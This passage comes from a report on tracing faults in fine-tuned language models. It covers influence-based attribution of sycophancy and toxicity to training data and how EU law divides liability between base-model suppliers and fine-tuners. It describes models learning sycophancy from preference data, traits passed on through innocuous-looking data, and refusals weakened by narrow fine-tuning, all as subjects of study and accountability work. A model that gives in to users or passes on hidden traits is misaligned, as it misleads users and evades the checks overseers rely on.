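The cause was the choice of models that wrote the answers. In much of the data, a large Qwen model had written every preferred answer and a very small one every rejected answer. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to users. When Blank and colleagues trained a model on only this part of the data, its sycophancy rate was 35%. When they swapped the preferred and rejected answers, the rate fell to 0.6%. They then made 15 versions of the data with different pairs of models. The ratio between the sycophancy rates of the two models in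 each pair explained about three-quarters of the variation in the trained models' rates.

This resembles subliminal learning, although here the models that wrote the data and the model that learned from it came from different families. Training on a random 75,000 pairs produced the full effect, so more than 70% of the data was unnecessary.

An investigator who finds no individual examples that caused the fault should therefore test larger groups of data, such as everything written by one model or everything from one supplier, before concluding that the fault came from the base model. Clean fine-tuning would also have revealed this fault if different models had written the clean data, but a keyword search like the one OpenAI ran for goblins would not have.

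### Every ranking has a top

Some training example will always rank as the most influential for a behaviour, even if it had no important effect. If the scores of 100,000 examples were pure noise, the highest would typically be more than four standard deviations above the average. The top example might also look convincing, because people are good at finding a connection once they know which behaviour to explain.

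The researchers who measured Olmo 3's values stress that every ranking has a bottom as well as a top. In the lowest-ranked pairs in the OLMo 2 data, the preferred answer refused and the rejected one complied, which is the reverse of the highest-ranked pairs. The ranking describes both groups correctly, but it doesn't explain why the model learned more from the highest-ranked pairs.

Different methods also rank training examples differently. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. They used one method's scores to predict which of two examples another method would rank higher. When one method was gradient-based and the other used activations or word overlap, the predictions were right less than 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They warn that someone acting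 in bad faith could try several methods and report the one that supports their claim.

In a dispute, the parties should agree, before anyone sees the results, on a method for ranking training examples by their influence on the behaviour. They can then test the ranking by training one model without the top-ranked examples and another without the same number of randomly chosen ones, repeating both runs with several seeds. If the two models misbehave equally often, the ranking has not identified the cause, even if the top-ranked examples look incriminating.

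### Tracing a fault back to pretraining

All of these experiments concern post-training data. Tracing a fault to the base model's pretraining is much harder, partly because suppliers rarely disclose the pretraining data. This can bias an inquiry against the developer, because if investigators have only the fine-tuning data, the most influential example they find will always be a fine-tuning example.

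The next obstacle is scale, because calculating a gradient for every pretraining document takes about as much compute as training on the whole dataset once more. Bao and colleagues avoid this by first selecting documents similar in meaning to the test question. That works for tracing facts, but it would exclude documents that cause a behaviour without resembling it.

Retraining is affordable only for small models. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on toxic language in a model with 160 million parameters. Removing the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but made the model's predictions of ordinary text 21% worse. Whole documents were too large a unit to score, because each score mixed toxic passages with common words and odd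 fragments. Coalson and colleagues had more success scoring individual tokens. Discouraging the model from learning roughly 2% of the tokens reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. For OLMo 3's sycophancy, by contrast, single pairs were too small a unit.

Even with all the data, the influence of a pretraining document has to pass through fine-tuning before it reaches the product. Bao and colleagues estimate how much gets through by assuming that fine-tuning keeps the weights close to where they started. In effect, they treat fine-tuning as minimising

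fine-tuning loss + (α/2) × (distance from the pretrained weights)²

where α sets how strongly the weights stay near their starting point. For a single weight, it follows that fine-tuning preserves this share of any change made in pretraining:

share preserved = α / (h + α)

Here h measures how firmly the fine-tuning data determine that weight. If the data have no bearing on it, h is 0 and the whole change survives. If h is nine times α, only 10% survives. This matches what Salman and colleagues saw in image classifiers, where biases persisted if the fine-tuning data never involved them. For a full model, the influence of a pretraining document is proportional to

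−b · (H_fine-tuning + αI)⁻¹ H_pretraining⁻¹ g

The two inverted matrices represent the two stages, and EK-FAC approximates both matrices. In the two pairs of models that Bao and colleagues checked, fine-tuning had moved the weights by no more than 8% of their overall size, so the assumption is at least plausible there. But real fine-tuning has no such penalty, and heavy training like Cursor's could move the weights much further.

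When the damping was small, the method was better than single-stage influence functions at finding the sentences behind facts that a fine-tuned model had learned, but it was still far from perfect. In one example, a fine-tuned model gave China as the origin of fortune cookies. The Wikipedia article that the method ranked as most influential stated that they are not a tradition in China and described a similar cookie from 19th-century Japan. The article is about the right subject, but it can hardly have taught the model the wrong answer.

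Bao and colleagues mention an alternative, SOURCE, which approximates the course of training and so handles several stages more naturally. SOURCE had outperformed influence functions on BERT and GPT-2, but they couldn't compare it with their method because its code wasn't available.

Other recent methods use checkpoints to follow influence over time. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) checks its estimates against leave-one-out retraining in a toy model, then applies them to the Pythia language models. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) covers all of pretraining for 18 Pythia models, using 154 checkpoints for each and no retraining. It estimates which data moved each model most towards its final weights, and finds that literature mattered more early in pretraining, while science and technology did later.

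An estimate like this could help an investigator decide which part of pretraining to examine. But data can move a model a long way towards its final weights without affecting the misbehaviour. Neither study traces a particular misbehaviour from pretraining into a fine-tuned product.

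## How do legal rules divide responsibility, and what could technical evidence add?

An investigator may be unable to tell how much of a fault came from the base model, especially if the supplier has not disclosed its pretraining data, but courts and regulators still have to reach a decision. In the European Union, the AI Act determines which company must document and test a model, and the revised Product Liability Directive determines who compensates an injured user.

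### The one-third rule

The AI Act places most of its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", normally the company that develops a model and puts it on the market. It doesn't specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider too. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) takes the view that this happens only when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. As an indication of such a change, it uses this test:

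compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

Compute means the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold applies, of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other. The fixed threshold can be much stricter. Suppose a supplier used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model without systemic risk. A modifier who knows this can use up to 10²⁴ FLOP without exceeding the threshold, but one who doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it can use only about a thirtieth as much.

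A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification, including the new training data, and needs a copyright policy only for that data. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission, assess the risk and reduce it.

The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

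### Applying the rule to Cursor

By Cursor's figures, its own training of Composer 2 used about three times as much compute as the base model's training, or nine times the threshold. Arguments about what to count would probably not change the result, because Cursor would have to exclude at least eight-ninths of its training compute to get down to the threshold. It could argue that some of its reinforcement learning doesn't qualify, since for a model without systemic risk the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the weights.

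Cursor would still become a provider under these rules only if Composer 2 is a general-purpose model. The EU's AI Office suggested in a preliminary version of the guidelines that a model able only to write code is too narrow to count, according to Hacker and Holweg in *The regulation of fine-tuning*. Hacker and Holweg disagree, because software runs everything from banks to medical devices.

When the Commission assesses systemic risk, it also adds the original model's compute to the modifier's. Composer 2's total would be about four times the base model's. If Moonshot used more than 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, the total would exceed 10²⁵, and the EU would presume that Composer 2 has systemic risk.

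### Small changes with large effects

The attraction of a compute test is certainty. A company can work out its compute from the chips it used:

compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed × average utilisation

The Commission accepts compute estimates with an error of up to 30%, and nobody has to test the model's behaviour. Most developers can see at once that they are far below the threshold. *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) describes an April 2025 draft that would have set fixed thresholds for modifiers. The Commission made the final threshold relative to the original model because training on the same data takes more compute in a larger model, so a fixed threshold would be stricter for people who modify large models.

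The test misses small modifications that cause a lot of harm. When a developer trains the same model further, the number of parameters cancels out, so comparing compute is roughly the same as comparing tokens. If the supplier trained on 15 trillion tokens, the developer would reach the threshold at 5 trillion. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each uses only 3 million tokens, over a million times fewer than the threshold. Yet 6,000 examples of insecure code were enough to make GPT-4o broadly misaligned.

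*Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) raises the same objection, based on experience in legal compliance, and adds that modifiers may struggle to estimate how much compute the supplier used. In principle, a small fine-tune could still make its developer a provider, because the one-third figure is only indicative. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* presents that figure as the specific condition for becoming a provider, so few small developers will expect these duties to apply to them.

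It is also unclear who should document a fine-tune that falls below the threshold. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, infers that the duty stays with the original provider, who may not know about the change. Orrick advises suppliers to write contracts that require customers to report fine-tuning, provide documentation and allow audits. Such terms would also help an investigator, but they could disqualify an open-weight supplier from the AI Act's exemptions for free and open-source models.

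Hacker and Holweg would keep the compute threshold and add "consequence scanning", a structured review of what could go wrong. A developer would normally become a provider if either test pointed to a substantial change. Fine-tuning on hate speech would count even if it used very little compute, while fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data generally would not. The review would catch many foreseeable harms, but a reviewer would probably approve the number lists used in subliminal learning, or the maths problems that weakened OLMo-2-13B's refusals.

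They also consider treating every fine-tune as a substantial change unless thorough tests show otherwise, but think this would burden smaller companies too much. A short standard test that gives the base and fine-tuned models a few hundred harmful requests might be a reasonable compromise.

The AI Act already uses a risk-based test for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment. A company that substantially modifies such a system becomes its provider if the system remains high-risk. But Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk uses to December 2027, and those for safety components in regulated products to August 2028.

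### Who compensates an injured user?

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defective product even if it took reasonable care, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Composer 2 came out in March 2026, so the old law still applies to it unless a later substantial modification makes it a new product.

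Someone injured by a fine-tuned product can claim against its developer as the manufacturer, and also against the base model's supplier if the base model was a defective component that made the product defective. When both are liable, either may have to pay the full amount, and neither can reduce what it owes the claimant by showing that the other contributed. The claimant therefore doesn't need a two-by-two experiment to find out how much of the harm came from each.

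The rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds a product on a model supplied this way, the company is liable for the model's defects and the supplier is not, even if the product inherited the fault unchanged.

A claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but several rules make this easier:

- Once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. This can include new documents compiled from the company's records, and the court can require them to be easy to understand.
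- If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective.
- The court must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. Failing to log a product's operation where the law requires it can count.
- If proof would still be excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. In the Directive's explanatory recitals, the European Union gives the example of a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

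The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The Directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so it does not oblige the supplier to hand over its checkpoints if a claimant sues only the developer.

The Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and damage to data that isn't used for work at all. It doesn't cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial losses by themselves. As ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses their money.

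Other laws may cover those losses. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps left when the EU withdrew a separate proposal for an AI Liability Directive. According to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), EU lawmakers were still divided in October 2026 over bringing back AI liability rules.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other parties' share of the fault. A developer who fine-tuned a supplier's base model can therefore try to show that the fault came from the base model.

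### Defences that depend on where the fault came from

Under the EU Directive, a supplier can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the base model. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software or a substantial modification within its control, and control includes modifications it authorises or consents to. A supplier that sells fine-tuning as a service may therefore be unable to use the defence. The position is less clear for open-weight models, because it is uncertain whether a licence that permits changes counts as consent to a particular change.

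Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a developer that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, then supplies it commercially, becomes a manufacturer itself. Where product safety rules don't set their own threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk. Because this test doesn't depend on compute, a fine-tune that uses little compute could currently make a developer a manufacturer under the Directive without making it a provider under the AI Act. Hacker and Holweg argue that a developer who becomes a new provider should also become a new manufacturer, and vice versa.

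The developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification didn't affect. This rule is easy to apply to a car with new brakes and its original engine, but ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged but still changes the model's output. A developer might argue that an inherited behaviour counts as an unaffected part, and support this with tests showing the same rate of misbehaviour before and after fine-tuning. It is unclear whether a court would accept that argument.

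Either company can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time. This defence doesn't depend on what the company itself knew, and member states can restrict it. For products released under the new rules, a developer will find it hard to claim that emergent misalignment was undiscoverable, because researchers described it in 2025.

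### What technical evidence could settle

Technical evidence could help most in showing whether the defect existed at release. If the original base model misbehaves as often as the product, the supplier will struggle to argue that the defect came later. If the base model behaves well, Hacker and Holweg consider it reasonable to attribute the fault to the developer's customisation. That conclusion is premature, because fine-tuning could also have elicited a tendency already present in the base model, or the two could have interacted to produce the fault.

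A base model could be defective even if it behaves well until someone fine-tunes it. Courts must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use, and fine-tuning is foreseeable if the supplier sells the model for that purpose. An investigator could test for such a defect by fine-tuning the base model on several ordinary datasets. If fine-tuning on most of them made the model dangerous, the claimant would have a good argument that the supplier's product was unsafe for its intended use.

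Technical evidence is less suited to dividing the cost. A company that has compensated the claimant can seek a contribution from the other under national law, and the Directive gives no formula for the split. Suppose a court divided €1 million in proportion to the excess misbehaviour in the invented example from the start of this report. The supplier would owe nothing or €947,000, depending on which component we swapped first. Under the Shapley value it would owe €474,000, or €132,000 with the alternative reference model. A court would do better to consider what each company knew and could have prevented, and use the experiments to check their factual claims.

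Choosing a repair may take less certain evidence than assigning legal responsibility, because engineers can test whether the repair works. If the fault is inherited from the base model, the supplier should investigate other products built on that model. If the developer's fine-tuning data introduced the fault, removing that data and retraining may be enough. If the fault comes from an interaction between the base model and the fine-tuning, either company may be able to fix the product, and the company most to blame may not be the one that can do so most cheaply.

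These uses remain largely untested in the EU. No court has yet decided a case under the new Directive because it doesn't apply until 9 December 2026. The Commission has been able to fine providers only since August.

### Evidence held by interested parties

The supplier and the developer each hold part of the evidence, so each could choose tests, reference models or random seeds that favour its own side. The supplier could even present a corrected version of the base model as the original.

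Courts can reduce these problems by appointing an independent expert. The Directive lets courts restrict access to trade secrets, so the expert could test both companies' models without either company seeing the other's. The Commission can also request information from providers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself, although it would need the original checkpoints to trace a fault.

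To prevent substitutions, a supplier could publish a hash of each model at release, which is a short code calculated from the model's file. Changing even one weight would almost certainly change the hash, so anyone could check whether a model presented in court was the one the developer had received.

### Records that would make tracing possible

Disclosure covers only evidence that a defendant still has. Companies that want to be able to trace a fault later should therefore decide what to keep before they start training.

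| Record | Who should keep it | What an investigator could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version and hash of the base model | Supplier and developer | Confirm that everyone is testing the same model |
| Checkpoints before and after each training stage | Whoever ran the stage | Find out when the behaviour appeared |
| Training data, including which model generated any of it | Whoever ran the stage | Repeat the fine-tuning on another base model, or look for a trait passed on by the generating model |
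| Training code, method, settings and random seeds | Whoever ran the stage | Reproduce the fault and avoid a misleading change of method |
| Rewards and the scores they gave to individual answers | Whoever ran the stage | Look for incentives such as the one behind OpenAI's goblins |
| Test prompts, complete answers and the grader's version | Supplier and developer | Repeat the tests under the same conditions |
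| System prompt, settings, retrieved documents and tool results from the incident | Company operating the product | Check whether the fault came from outside the weights |

Hacker and Holweg also recommend keeping the base model and creating a database of general-purpose models and their modifications. Storage need not be a serious obstacle for a small developer. A model with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 GB at two bytes per weight, so saving a checkpoint after each of four training stages would take about 64 GB. Under the Directive, the right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product's release, or 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear, so companies would need to keep these records long after they had replaced the model.
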